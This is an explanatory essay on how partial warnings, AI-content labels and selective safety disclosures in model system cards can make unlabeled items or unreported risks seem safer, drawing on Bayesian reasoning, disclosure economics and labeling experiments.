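# When partial safety labels make unlabeled things look safe

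## What a missing label can mean

The implied truth effect is a rise in belief in unlabeled items caused by warnings on other items. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) named the effect and first tested for it, using fact-check warnings on news headlines. The same worry now applies to disclosures about AI. Platforms label some AI-made pictures and miss others. Developers publish documents that cover only some of a model's risks, and reports that a model falls below some dangerous level of ability. People who rely on these labels and reports have to decide what to conclude about anything they don't cover.

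*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with German Instagram users that used a mock feed of twelve posts. Six show real news photographs, and six show pictures generated or altered with AI, including one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring, which never happened. In one version of the feed, three of the six AI pictures, picked at random, carry the label "AI-generated" and a line explaining that the post contains media made with artificial intelligence. The other three have no label. A reader could therefore scroll past all three labels and then come to the Tyson picture without one.

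The Tyson picture has no label because the random draw skipped it, not because anyone cleared it. But by now the reader has good evidence that somebody labels AI pictures in this feed, so they may naturally suppose that person looked at this one and found nothing wrong with it.

The implied authenticity effect occurs when unlabeled pictures look more authentic because others carry AI labels. It is the implied truth effect with AI labels in place of fact-check warnings. Shane, Saltz and Leibowicz had earlier asked about an "implied un-manipulated effect" in *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, but that name didn't catch on. Both effects differ from the warning effect, in which people believe or share an item less because it carries a warning itself.

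How much trust an unlabeled post deserves depends on coverage, the share of relevant items, or of relevant risks, that someone checked. Suppose the three labels came from a checker who never errs and who checked half the feed, leaving nine unlabeled posts, three of them fake. Someone who knew all this should give an unlabeled post two chances in three of being genuine. The figure was one in two before the labels were added, so slightly more trust is justified. False reassurance is confidence beyond what the true coverage justifies, which in this example is the excess confidence of a reader who takes all nine posts for real. Actual readers know neither how many fakes are in the feed nor how many posts anyone checked.

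### Four reasons for a blank

An item can lack a label for at least four reasons, and all of them look the same on the screen:

1. Nobody checked it.
2. Somebody checked it and it passed.
3. Somebody checked it and withheld the result.
4. It falls outside what the scheme covers.

Most news headlines are never checked. Pennycook and colleagues point out that producing misinformation is much easier than assessing it, so fact-checkers will almost certainly catch only a small fraction of it. When a fact-checker does read a story and finds it accurate, a scheme that uses only warnings has no way to record that result, so the story looks the same as one nobody checked. A verification label, which shows that someone checked an item and it passed, would distinguish the two.

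Companies can withhold information by making it hard to find or by not publishing it at all. Meta explains on its help page that when a file carries a signal that AI modified it rather than created it, the "AI info" label appears in the post's menu, where few people are likely to look, and not directly on the post. A company can also test its product and publish nothing about it, so outsiders don't see the test or the reason for withholding it. The reason may be decent (a detailed account of what a model got right about pathogens could itself do harm) or bad.

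Every labeling scheme has a limited scope, so a missing label can mean that the scheme doesn't cover the content. Meta requires uploaders to declare realistic AI video and audio, but not still images. YouTube, in *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, exempts unrealistic content and minor edits. An AI picture of a man riding a bull can therefore appear on Facebook unlabeled even though nobody broke a rule or missed anything.

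A single picture can be in more than one of these four states. Google's AI models embed an invisible watermark called SynthID in the pictures they make, and people can check for it with Google's Gemini app. If the app finds no watermark, then according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* the picture didn't come from Google's AI, though another company's system may have made it. The picture has passed a check for Google's tools but remains unchecked for everyone else's. OpenAI has adopted SynthID too, but Gemini can't recognize the watermark in a ChatGPT picture, so people have to check for it with OpenAI's own detector. Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID Detector Confuses Results Within Same Chat* (2026) concludes that fact-checkers can treat a watermark as very strong evidence that AI was used, but can't treat a missing one as comparable evidence that it wasn't.

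An unlabeled item looks safer by comparison when the labels are warnings, but less trustworthy when they are credentials. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, promotes a credential of this kind, a signed record of where a picture came from, which honest publishers would attach to their own work. Its working group hopes that people will one day treat a picture without such a record as suspect (*Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials*, 2026). Some feeds now carry both warnings and credentials, which gives readers reason both to trust and to doubt an unlabeled picture.

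### The three disclosures

The most familiar example is the label that platforms put on AI-generated content. When software from a company such as Adobe or OpenAI creates or edits a picture, it writes a signal into the file, and the platform reads that signal on upload and labels the post. Uploaders can also declare AI content themselves. The signal is often a Content Credential, a signed record of the file's history in a format set by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). AI content can go unlabeled because some tools write no signal, other software strips it out, and some platforms don't look for it. People see these labels while scrolling and give them only a second or two. Meta acknowledges on a help page that some AI content lacks the information needed to identify it, but nothing on an unlabeled post shows whether any of these failures occurred, or which one.

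A model card or system card is a developer's public document describing a model or product, its tests and its known limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format as a one- or two-page record of what a model is for, which uses are out of scope, and how well it performs for different groups of people. The intended readers included engineers choosing a model, policymakers, and people affected by the model's decisions. The template also asks developers to list the factors likely to matter for performance and the factors they actually evaluated, and to explain any difference between the two lists. In the paper's sample card for a smile detector, race and skin type are among the factors likely to matter, but the results cover only age and gender because the test data had no annotations for the other factors. If the card had included only the second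 list, readers couldn't have learned from it that race and skin type were likely to matter but had not been evaluated.

Developers have since used the format for much larger systems. The research institute Simula, in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes system cards as technical reports on how developers build, evaluate and deploy AI systems, and as an important mechanism of public accountability. The word "system" can matter because the same model can have different safeguards, as in the two configurations covered by Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. What a card omits depends largely on which harms the developer set out to test. A risk domain is one kind of harm a developer may test for, such as cyberattack, biological weapons or manipulation. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic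 explains that it tested the model's overall level of risk in several areas, as its Responsible Scaling Policy outlines. That policy is Anthropic's own safety framework, so for this part of the card the company wrote both the list of areas and the report on them. Someone worried about a harm that isn't on the list may find neither a result for it nor a note that the result is missing.

Capability-threshold reports are narrower. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. The developer picks a risk domain, sets a threshold, tests the model and reports whether the model reaches it. Governments, outside researchers and business customers have the most reason to read the full document. Everyone else will probably see it summarized in a sentence of a news story. Anthropic's first Risk Report under version 3 of its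 policy is broader, since it assesses what the company's models can do together with the protections around them. It says at the start that it concentrates on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". That frank statement of scope is the sort of detail that gets lost when somebody shortens the finding to "low risk".

A finding of "below the threshold" is a bit like passing a breath test. A driver who passes is under the legal limit for alcohol but may still have had a drink, and the test doesn't check eyesight or brakes. Likewise, a model below a developer's threshold for cyberattacks may be just below it, may do kinds of damage the threshold wasn't meant to cover, and may be excellent at manipulation.

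### Two gaps

A missing label can mislead in two ways. The first is a *coverage gap*, where some items never get checked for the property that the label marks. The Tyson picture, for example, is AI-made but lacks the label meant to mark AI-made pictures. Better detection would close the gap for pictures, and more fact-checkers would close it for headlines.

In a *property gap*, readers take a missing label as evidence about a property that wasn't checked. This can happen even when every item is checked for some other property. Suppose a platform labels every AI picture, and someone posts a genuine photograph of a flood from ten years ago, claiming that it shows yesterday's storm. The photograph correctly gets no label, since no AI was involved. A reader who has learned that the platform never misses an AI picture may then believe the claim. More coverage doesn't help, and it could make things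 worse, because readers would have more reason to trust that unlabeled pictures aren't AI and could mistake that for evidence of when they were taken.

People can easily go from thinking a picture is "not AI-made" to thinking it is "true". *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* distinguishes the authenticity of a picture from the veracity of the accompanying claim, and warns that when platforms label only some AI media, people may read a missing label as a sign of either or both. The two can be hard to separate even in a carefully designed study, such as the one by Pawelczyk and colleagues. The label in one group concerned how the picture was made, but the researchers asked people whether the event in it had really happened. Those questions are much the same for a fake of Tyson in the ring, but not for the old flood.

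Label designers know that a label can report one property while readers infer another. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) separates labels about how a picture was made from labels about its potential to mislead, and notes that people may take a mark of origin as a hint about credibility even when it carries little information about that. *C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025) disclaims any judgment on whether the history recorded in a credential is "true". A valid credential shows that the record is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it, and that the signer is on a list of trusted parties. The gap is less obvious with warnings on headlines. Fact-checkers mostly put these on stories that are plainly false, so a slanted account of a real event will usually go without one however many fact-checkers there are. Pennycook and colleagues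 worry that such stories may seem more credible when they appear alongside stories with warnings.

Safety documents can have both gaps at once. If a developer never tested for manipulation, that's a coverage gap. A property gap occurs when the developer tested thoroughly for help with biological weapons and found little, and a customer concludes that the model is safe for teenagers, which more testing on biological weapons won't fix.

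### Flagging others and reporting on oneself

The main difference between the headline case and the safety documents is that fact-checkers flag other people's content, while developers choose what to report about their own products. This changes what a missing label suggests. When a headline carries no warning, the most likely explanation is that the fact-checkers haven't got to it. A developer knows which tests it ran and decides which results to publish. A missing result might reflect a shortage of time, the lack of any good test, or a finding the company would rather not publicize. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged from the start that the accuracy of a card "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They doubted that anyone could soon standardize the format enough to prevent misleading cards, and wanted outside audits alongside them.

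AI content labels fall somewhere in between. When a platform reads a signal that a tool maker embedded, the person posting the picture has no say in whether it is labeled. When the platform relies on uploaders to declare AI content, the label depends on someone who may have a strong reason not to declare it. Shane and colleagues asked whether viewers can tell who applied a label and whether that was the right party to do it, and the same questions apply to whoever left a label off.

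A feed shows the unlabeled picture among the labeled ones, but a system card may not mention a risk domain that the developer never tested. If the card omits manipulation, for example, readers have to think of it themselves before they can feel falsely reassured about it in particular. Otherwise, they may form only a general impression that the developer was thorough. It isn't clear whether this makes the effect weaker, because there's no particular item to believe in more, or stronger, because nothing on the page prompts doubt.

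Pennycook and colleagues expected the implied truth effect to occur wherever it isn't feasible to warn about every misleading statement. They suggested looking for it when companies rebut false claims about their products, large organizations deal with rumors among staff, or health workers correct mistaken beliefs about vaccines. In each case, someone is responding to a claim that is already circulating. A developer deciding which of its own risks to write up is doing something rather different, so we need separate evidence that the effect extends from headlines to system cards.

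## What a careful reader should infer from silence: models and laboratory games

Alongside their experiments, Pennycook and colleagues worked out what a perfectly rational reader would infer from a headline with no warning. This reader uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. The reader starts with some belief that the headline is true and guesses how likely fact-checkers are to have checked it and how often they get things wrong. Whatever these starting values are, the reader trusts unwarned headlines more once other headlines carry warnings. The implied truth effect therefore isn't necessarily a mistake, since some rise in belief is justified, but it is hard to know how much.

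A simple version of the model needs only three quantities. Let p be the reader's belief that the headline is true before any labels appear, c the probability that fact-checkers checked it, and e the probability that they reach the wrong verdict when they do. A true headline gets a warning only if fact-checkers check it and get it wrong, which has probability ce. A false headline gets one if they check it and get it right, which has probability c(1 − e). Everything else goes without a warning, so Bayes' rule gives:

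Belief in an unwarned headline = p(1 − ce) / [p(1 − ce) + (1 − p)(1 − c(1 − e))]

If fact-checkers check at least some headlines and are right more often than wrong (e below one half), a false headline is more likely to get a warning than a true one. The headlines without warnings are therefore slightly more likely to be true than headlines overall. The "two chances in three" for the Instagram feed in the previous section comes from the same formula, with c at one half and e at zero.

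Take a reader who thinks a headline is as likely to be true as false (p = 0.5), and fact-checkers who err one time in twenty (e = 0.05). The answer then depends on coverage:

| Chance that fact-checkers checked the headline | Belief in the headline if it has no warning |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.51 |
| 25% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.65 |
| 75% | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0.95 |

If fact-checkers check only 5% of headlines, the absence of a warning should barely change a reader's belief that a headline is true. A reader who thinks they check 75% will be falsely reassured, putting the probability at 0.77 when only 0.51 is justified. A reader who guessed 25% would be off by only 0.05. People can therefore be quite wrong about coverage without much harm, as long as they don't think fact-checkers check nearly everything. Some apparently do think this. Pennycook and colleagues showed people warnings on some headlines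 and asked some of those people about the rest. Of those asked, 21.5% answered that fact-checkers had checked and verified the headlines without warnings.

Readers need to know the coverage, c, only when a headline has no warning. A warning shows that somebody checked the headline, so c drops out of the calculation. In this example, belief falls to 0.05 whether fact-checkers cover a twentieth of the news or all of it.

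If fact-checkers also add verification labels to every headline that passes, readers don't need to know c, the probability that a headline is checked. A headline is then blank only if nobody checked it, which has probability 1 − c for true and false headlines alike. That factor cancels, so belief in a blank headline returns to the prior, p. This is a large advantage because hardly anyone knows the real value of c. The cancellation assumes that fact-checkers choose headlines without regard to whether they're true. If they target dubious headlines, as they probably do, an unchecked headline is still a little more likely to be true than the average headline.

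### When ignorance is evidence

An argument from ignorance concludes that something is true because nobody has shown otherwise. Logic textbooks have long listed it as a fallacy, and the stock example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. But concluding that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects seems reasonable if somebody has looked for them. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, concluded that the textbook examples are weak arguments, not unsound ones. These examples have the same structure as ordinary scientific inferences but have poor premises.

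Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, explain that the strength of the drug argument depends on how often the test catches a toxic drug, how often it gives a false alarm for a harmless one, and how likely the drug was to be toxic before the test. Suppose the drug has a 50% chance of being toxic, and the test gives a false alarm for 5% of harmless drugs. If the test catches 90% of toxic drugs, a clean result raises the chance that the drug is harmless from 50% to about 90%. If it catches only 10%, a clean result raises that chance to about 51%. The argument for ghosts is likewise weak because nobody trusts any test to detect a ghost, and also because ghosts seemed unlikely to begin with.

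A headline without a warning has in effect tested negative for falsehood. With 5% coverage and the error rate used above, that test catches fewer than 5% of false headlines, so a negative result is only weak evidence that a headline is true.

Some records are complete enough that an omission is nearly conclusive. If the timetable for the 13:00 from King's Cross to Newcastle doesn't list Hatfield, the train doesn't stop there. Philosophers call this epistemic closure: if the thing were so, the record would show it. Hahn and colleagues treat closure as a matter of degree, using the example of a staff picnic whose organizer reports that Smith hasn't said he's not coming. That is no reason to expect Smith if nobody has replied yet, but it means he's coming if everybody has. In between, confidence that he's coming should grow with the number of replies.

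The inference about Smith and the one behind the implied truth effect both conclude that something is so because no source says it isn't. In one of their experiments, Hahn and colleagues had 72 students rate arguments of this form, along with plainer ones, about a library catalogue, a train timetable, hospital notes and newspaper reports of a secret treaty. On a scale up to 10, the students gave this form 3.36 on average, and 6.16 for the library, where the argument was that a book must be on the shelf because the catalogue didn't say it was missing. So they didn't dismiss the form as a fallacy, though they always rated a direct statement that the thing was so more highly. This fits the Bayesian view that silence can be stronger or weaker evidence depending on where it occurs. It doesn't show that people weigh silence correctly, since nobody knows how complete the students thought each record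 was.

A later paper, *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations*, objects that some arguments from ignorance are good even when nobody can assume that the truth would have come out. For example, courts acquit defendants who haven't been proved guilty. But an acquittal settles only how to treat the defendant, and the jurors may still think the defendant did it. A reader who wants to know whether an unlabeled headline is true or an unreported risk is real still has to ask how likely the labels or reports were to reveal a problem.

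### A developer that reports one risk

Fact-checkers publish the failures and say nothing about the rest. A developer reporting on its own model may instead publish the successes and leave out the failures, which changes what a reader should infer from silence.

Suppose half of developers are careful and half are careless, and outsiders can't tell which are which. A careful developer's model has a 0.9 chance of being safe in any given risk domain, and a careless developer's model has a 0.5 chance. A reader who knows nothing else should give a new model a 0.7 chance of being safe from misuse for manipulation, the average of the two. Now the developer reports that the model passed its tests for cyberattacks. Assume that the tests are never wrong, that the developer would also have published a failure, and that it tested nothing else.

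Careful developers pass more often, so the pass raises the chance that this developer is careful from 0.5 to 0.64. That in turn raises the chance that the model is safe on manipulation to 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 0.76. The reader can therefore legitimately infer something about manipulation from a document that doesn't mention it.

Passes in three domains would raise the probability that the untested domain is safe to 0.84, but no number of passes could raise it above 0.9. Passes are only evidence that the developer is careful, and careful developers fail one time in ten. A reader who wrongly concluded that the developer had tested for manipulation and found nothing would put the probability at 1, and the gap between 0.76 and 1 is false reassurance.

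The 0.9 and 0.5 are made up for the example, and the result depends heavily on them. If careful and careless developers did equally well, or if care over one risk were unrelated to care over another, the pass would leave the manipulation figure at 0.7. Passes might also be correlated for reasons other than care. A model that can't help with a cyberattack may just be weak, and a weak model is probably worse at manipulating people too.

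The conclusion is different if we change the last two assumptions. The developer now tests for manipulation as well as cyberattacks and publishes only passes, and the reader knows both of these things. The document still reports a pass on cyberattacks and doesn't mention manipulation. The reader can now be certain that the model failed on manipulation, so the chance that it's safe there is zero. Under the earlier assumptions, the same document was mildly encouraging.

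### Unraveling

Economists were already studying this kind of incriminating silence by 1980. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) asks what buyers should think of a seller who doesn't fully describe the goods. His example is a box that holds from zero to 100 apples. The seller can't lie, but can print the exact number on the box, print something vaguer such as "at least three", or print nothing, and knows the number in every case.

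Suppose buyers at first assume an unlabeled box holds the average number of apples, 50. Every seller with more than 50 then does better by labeling the box. Only boxes of 50 or fewer stay unlabeled, so buyers lower their guess to 25. Now sellers with between 25 and 50 apples also do better by labeling theirs, and the guess falls again. This continues until buyers assume an unlabeled box is empty. Economists call this unraveling. The same reasoning applies to vague labels. Buyers can infer that a box labeled "at least six" holds exactly six apples, because a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven".

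In a competitive market, it is fairly obvious that sellers will disclose their quality, because good sellers want buyers to be able to tell them from bad ones. Grossman thought it remarkable that a seller with no competitors, no repeat customers and every reason to mislead would also disclose it. Buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller has disclosed, and the seller, knowing this, discloses everything. If this is right, a law that forces sellers to disclose would add nothing to a law that forbids them to lie.

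Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one, but can't misreport any. The model could also describe a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator. In equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing what it does, the buyer or regulator adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any missing information is very bad.

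A reader who applied this to a system card would treat every missing result as a failure. That is the opposite of the implied truth effect, and it would make partial disclosure fairly harmless, since nobody could gain by leaving things out. But the result needs strong assumptions. In Grossman's version, the seller can't lie, disclosure costs nothing, buyers can check the claim afterward for free, and they know that the seller knows the answer. Many things other than apples don't meet these conditions. In Grossman's example, a doctor could explain a contribution to the study of ulcers only by putting the patient through four years of medical school. The doctor could quickly claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world instead, but the patient couldn't check that. Many claims about the safety of an AI system are more like the doctor's than the apple seller's.

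Milgrom's extreme skepticism also requires that the decision-maker can detect any withholding. A regulator who gives a developer a list of ten tests can see when only eight results come back, but someone who downloads a system card from a company's website has no such list and may not know that results are missing.

### When the sender may know nothing

Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed in 1985 that the unraveling stops partway when outsiders can't tell whether a silent company has anything to disclose.

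Suppose that half the sellers in the apple example have never counted their apples and can't prove that they haven't. A silent seller may be hiding a small number or may simply not know. Buyers can't assume that an unlabeled box is empty, because many unlabeled boxes belong to sellers who don't know, and these hold 50 apples on average. As a result, sellers who know they have more than about 41 apples say so, those who know they have fewer stay silent, and buyers value an unlabeled box at about 41 apples. This helps a seller who knows they have only five apples, but it hurts sellers who don't know their number, because their boxes are valued at 41 apples instead of 50. If nine sellers in ten knew their number, the cutoff would fall to about 24, and if all of them did, it would fall to zero, which is Grossman's result.

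The same reasoning covers cases between the two versions of the developer example, in which silence about manipulation left the chance of safety on manipulation at either 0.76 or zero. Suppose developers of both kinds test for manipulation with some probability and publish the result only if the model passes. If that probability is one half, a reader who sees a pass on cyberattacks and silence on manipulation should put the chance of safety on manipulation at about 0.61, which is lower than before the reader opened the document. If the probability is one in four, the figure is 0.70, so even this modest suspicion of a hidden failure almost exactly cancels the reassurance from the reported pass.

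Whether silence should raise or lower belief in a claim depends on whether the source is more likely to stay silent when the claim is true or when it is false. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) includes arguments from ignorance in a general Bayesian account of argument strength. *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) builds on that account to explain why positive remarks can hurt a candidate. In its example, a reference letter for a would-be mathematics student mentions only that the student is punctual and looks smart. Both are good qualities, but the letter hurts the student because a mathematics teacher who had something good to report about the student's mathematics would have reported it.

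Harris and colleagues gave 95 students a fictional university application and asked how far they favored admitting the applicant, before and after reading a reference. Support fell when the faint praise, a remark about punctuality, came from a teacher who had taught the applicant mathematics throughout the last two years of school. There was no reliable change when it came from a personal tutor who met the applicant once a term. When the teacher first praised the applicant's mathematics at length, the same remark raised support slightly. These results fit Dye's reasoning, since people counted silence about the applicant's mathematics against the applicant when the referee must have known about it, but not when the referee probably didn't.

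Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, found much the same with politicians. Their 325 participants read short dialogues in which a government politician ignores a question about whether a tax reform has made the country richer, or whether it has worsened the national debt, and then rated what a listener should believe about the reform. They took silence about the good outcome as a sign that it hadn't happened and silence about the bad outcome as a sign that it had. They drew these conclusions more strongly when the politician was the finance minister than when it was a junior member of parliament who might not have known, and more strongly when the question came up in parliament, where lying was illegal, than when a journalist asked it in the street. A separate group had estimated how biased and how well informed each politician would be, and a Bayesian model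 using those estimates accounted for 98% of the variation in average ratings across the eight versions of the dialogue.

So people can reason about silence rather well, but both experiments made the silence hard to miss. The dialogues state that the politician ignored a question, and anyone reading a reference for a mathematics course already wonders about the applicant's mathematics. The participants also had no money at stake.

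### A disclosure game for money

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tests unraveling in a very simple game. One player, the sender, sees a secret whole number from one to five and either reports it truthfully or reports nothing. The other player, the receiver, then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for a closer guess, and the sender earns more when the guess is higher.

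In theory, a receiver who has thought it through should guess one whenever the sender is silent. If receivers met silence with a guess of three, the average, senders with a four or a five would report their number. The silent senders would then have a one, two or three, so receivers should guess two. Senders with a three would then report, followed by senders with a two. Only senders with a one have nothing to gain by reporting.

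Senders disclosed favorable numbers, as the theory predicts, but contrary to the theory they withheld unfavorable ones. How much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers' guesses were strongly related to their own stated beliefs, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Many receivers believed that silent senders had better numbers than they actually had.

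The result supports the theory's prediction that good news gets disclosed, but counts against its prediction that receivers assume the worst about silence. Dye's explanation for incomplete unraveling doesn't apply, because every sender knew the number and every receiver knew that. The game doesn't contradict the findings about politicians and references. Those experiments showed mainly that people adjust their beliefs in the right direction when a source is silent. The receivers may have done that too, but they didn't adjust enough, and senders with poor numbers profited.

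Receivers were not skeptical enough when they got no repeated feedback, and such feedback is rare outside the laboratory. After several rounds of guessing three and being told the number was one, a player can learn what silence means. Someone who reads a system card with no result for manipulation will probably never find out whether a result exists or what it would have been. People who scroll past an unlabeled headline seldom learn whether it was true. If receivers need repeated correction to become skeptical enough, these readers are unlikely to learn this from experience.

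The game was also easier than ordinary life because a receiver always knew that a number existed and that the sender hadn't reported it. In ordinary life, people first have to notice that something is missing. *Missing Product Information Doesn't Bother Consumers as Much as It Should* describes a series of experiments in which people were much too forgiving of information that others had deliberately withheld. The article warns that people may not notice what's missing, and that even those who do may draw the wrong conclusion.

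### Omission neglect

Consumer psychologists call the failure to notice or account for missing information "omission neglect." *Omission Neglect in Consumer Psychology* gives several reasons for it. Missing facts don't stand out, people tend to overlook them when judging one product at a time, and the facts that are present can keep people from thinking about the missing ones. People also start from what the available facts suggest and then adjust too little for what is missing.

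In a 1992 study, people with little or moderate knowledge of cameras rated a camera about as highly, and felt about as confident, after reading a few good things about it as after reading many. Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003), in *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, ran three experiments to find out why. They suspected that people without firm views on what makes a good camera take their criteria from the description. If it covers the lens and the battery, these readers would assume those are the features that matter, and the description would seem nearly complete.

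In the first experiment, 171 students each read four comments about a bicycle and then listed the features that matter most in a bicycle. The description had two versions that covered different features, so the researchers could compare features a student had read about with features that only other students had read about. On average, students listed 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of the four they hadn't. Students who knew a lot about bicycles listed the two kinds about equally, but there were only 18 of them.

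One could object that the students were being sensible. People normally expect a speaker to mention what's relevant, so a comment about the paint job is some evidence that paint matters. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the students' judgments, because experts would presumably expect relevance from a speaker as much as anyone. That reply isn't very strong, because an expert already knows what matters in a bicycle and doesn't need to infer it from what a speaker mentions. For a system card, which explanation is right may not matter much. Readers who trust the developer to have covered everything important will overlook a missing domain, and so will readers who never consider whether anything is missing.

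In the second experiment, 83 students judged a car from a radio advertisement that gave its price and three good points. Some also read about another car at a similar price, with six good points that the first advertisement hadn't mentioned. On a scale from −4 to +4, students who judged the first car alone rated it 1.29, and those who also read about the second car rated the first 0.66. The comparison seems to have reminded students that there was more to know about the first car, since those who read about both no longer gave extra importance to the three points in its advertisement.

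For the third experiment, the researchers borrowed an idea from studies of fault trees, which list the ways something can go wrong. People in those studies estimated how often each of several faults, and "all other problems", stop a car from starting. When the list left out three of the six named faults, people should have added the missing share to "all other problems", but they mostly spread it over the faults that were left.

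Sanbonmatsu and colleagues did the same with the features of a car. Ninety-eight business students read about three good features, then divided 100% of importance among the items on a list that always ended with "all other attributes". Students whose list named only those three features gave them 80.8% of the weight, though they could have put most of it on "all other attributes". The same three features got 34.7% from students whose list named nine. Students with the short list also liked the car more, rating it 1.65 against 0.31.

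Omission neglect works differently from the implied truth effect in the headline model. The Bayesian reader sees an unwarned headline, thinks about who might have checked it, and believes it a little more. The students with the short list judged the car only on the features they were given, without forming a favorable opinion of its brakes or resale value. A reader of a safety document could likewise become too confident in a model without holding any belief about its capacity for manipulation. Asking whether the developer tested for manipulation might lower the reader's confidence, much as the list of nine features did, but it would also make the original mistake hard to observe.

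## Experiments with fact-check warnings on news

How much people trust a headline with no warning depends on what they assume about the fact-checkers, so we can't work out the size of the implied truth effect from theory alone. Pennycook and colleagues measured it in two experiments with Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

### Study 1: belief

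In the summer of 2017, 5,271 people each rated 24 political headlines, 12 true and 12 fabricated, laid out like Facebook posts. The control group saw no warnings. Everyone else saw six of the false headlines marked "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", a warning Facebook had started using after the 2016 election. The instructions didn't explain the warning or mention how many headlines anyone had checked. Participants rated each headline's accuracy on a four-point scale, which the researchers rescaled to 0 to 1.

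False headlines received an average belief rating of 0.220 in the control group. In the group that saw warnings on some false headlines, the average was 0.187 for false headlines with a warning and 0.229 for those without one. True headlines, which never had a warning, averaged 0.530 in the control group and 0.542 in the warning group. In a regression on all the ratings, a warning lowered belief in a headline by 0.032, while having no warning when other headlines had one raised belief by 0.011 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.018). The researchers had planned a simpler analysis, which led to the same conclusions, but dropped it because it can give biased results.

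Both effects are small. A rise of 0.011 is equivalent to about one rating in thirty moving up one step on the four-point scale. Pennycook and colleagues suspect that many people didn't notice the warning or didn't understand it. Participants also answered whether they would share each story, but the effects on those answers were too small to distinguish from zero.

The paper appears to have swapped two averages. For false headlines that went against a participant's politics, it gives 0.187 with a warning and 0.164 without, which would mean that warnings increased belief. But the regression implies that warnings lowered belief in these headlines by about 0.022. Swapping the two numbers gives a fall of 0.023, and also produces the correct overall averages when they are combined with the figures for headlines that suited a participant's politics (0.253 without a warning, 0.210 with one). So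 warnings reduced belief in both kinds of headline, but by about twice as much for those that suited a participant's politics. The implied truth effect was about the same for both.

This reassurance may have been justified. In the group with warnings, 12 of the 18 unlabeled headlines were true, compared with 12 of 24 in the control group. Somebody who knew this should have raised their estimate of the chance that an unlabeled headline was true from one in two to two in three. The 0.011 rise in accuracy ratings doesn't look excessive next to that, though the comparison is loose because a rating isn't a probability. The danger is that people make the same inference on a real news feed, where fact-checkers have checked a much smaller share of the stories.

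### Study 2: sharing

The second experiment, in February 2019, asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines, half of them true. Everyone in it used social media and was willing to share political content there. This time the warning was hard to miss: the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. One group saw it on 12 of the 16 false headlines. Another group saw the same warnings plus a verification label, "TRUE", on 12 of the 16 true headlines. These are the shares of headlines that people would consider sharing:

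| Headline | No labels | Warnings only | Warnings and "TRUE" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a warning | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unlabeled | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, labeled "TRUE" | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unlabeled | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

Warnings cut the sharing of false headlines nearly in half, but false headlines without a warning were shared more than they would have been if no headlines had carried warnings. This increase, called the implied truth effect, was about as large as the increase from labeling a headline "TRUE".

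These effects are much larger than in Study 1, but we can't tell why because the studies differed in several ways. In this one, the warning was more prominent, more of the false headlines had one, the question was about sharing instead of belief, the participants were all people who share political content, and the researchers had explained the rules.

Before they started, participants read that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines. Those in the warnings-only group also read that a headline would go unlabeled if Snopes had found it true or hadn't checked it. Suppose a participant believed this and guessed that half the headlines were true. Out of 16 true and 16 false headlines, 12 false ones would get a warning, leaving 16 true and four false ones unlabeled. The participant should therefore have raised their estimate of the chance that an unlabeled headline was true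 from 50% to 80%, which was the actual share of unlabeled headlines that were true.

People may therefore have been reasoning soundly when they shared more unlabeled headlines, since 16 of these were true and only four were false. In Study 2, at least, the explanation of the labeling policy gave them a good reason to trust unlabeled headlines more. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), however, says the implied truth effect "survives explaining the labeling policy", which makes it sound like a mistake people keep making after being corrected.

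Afterwards, the researchers asked what a missing label meant. In the warnings-only group, 38.3% answered that fact-checkers had checked and verified the unlabeled headlines. This was partly right, since if Snopes had checked 75% of the true headlines, it had verified 12 of the 20 unlabeled ones. The best answer was that an unlabeled headline could be either verified or unchecked, but that wasn't an option, and only 6.3% wrote it in. The third group's answers are better evidence of misreading, because 16.0% of these participants thought the unlabeled headlines had been verified even though they had read that every headline Snopes found true would say "TRUE".

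### What the "TRUE" labels did

In the Bayesian model, verification labels should return belief in unlabeled headlines to its level before any labels appeared. In the experiment, however, participants who saw these labels shared unlabeled headlines less often than the control group did, whether the headlines were false (26.9% against 29.8%) or true (35.2% against 40.9%). Pennycook and colleagues take this as a sign that people consider more than accuracy when deciding what to share. For example, someone may worry about looking foolish for sharing an unverified story when verified ones are available.

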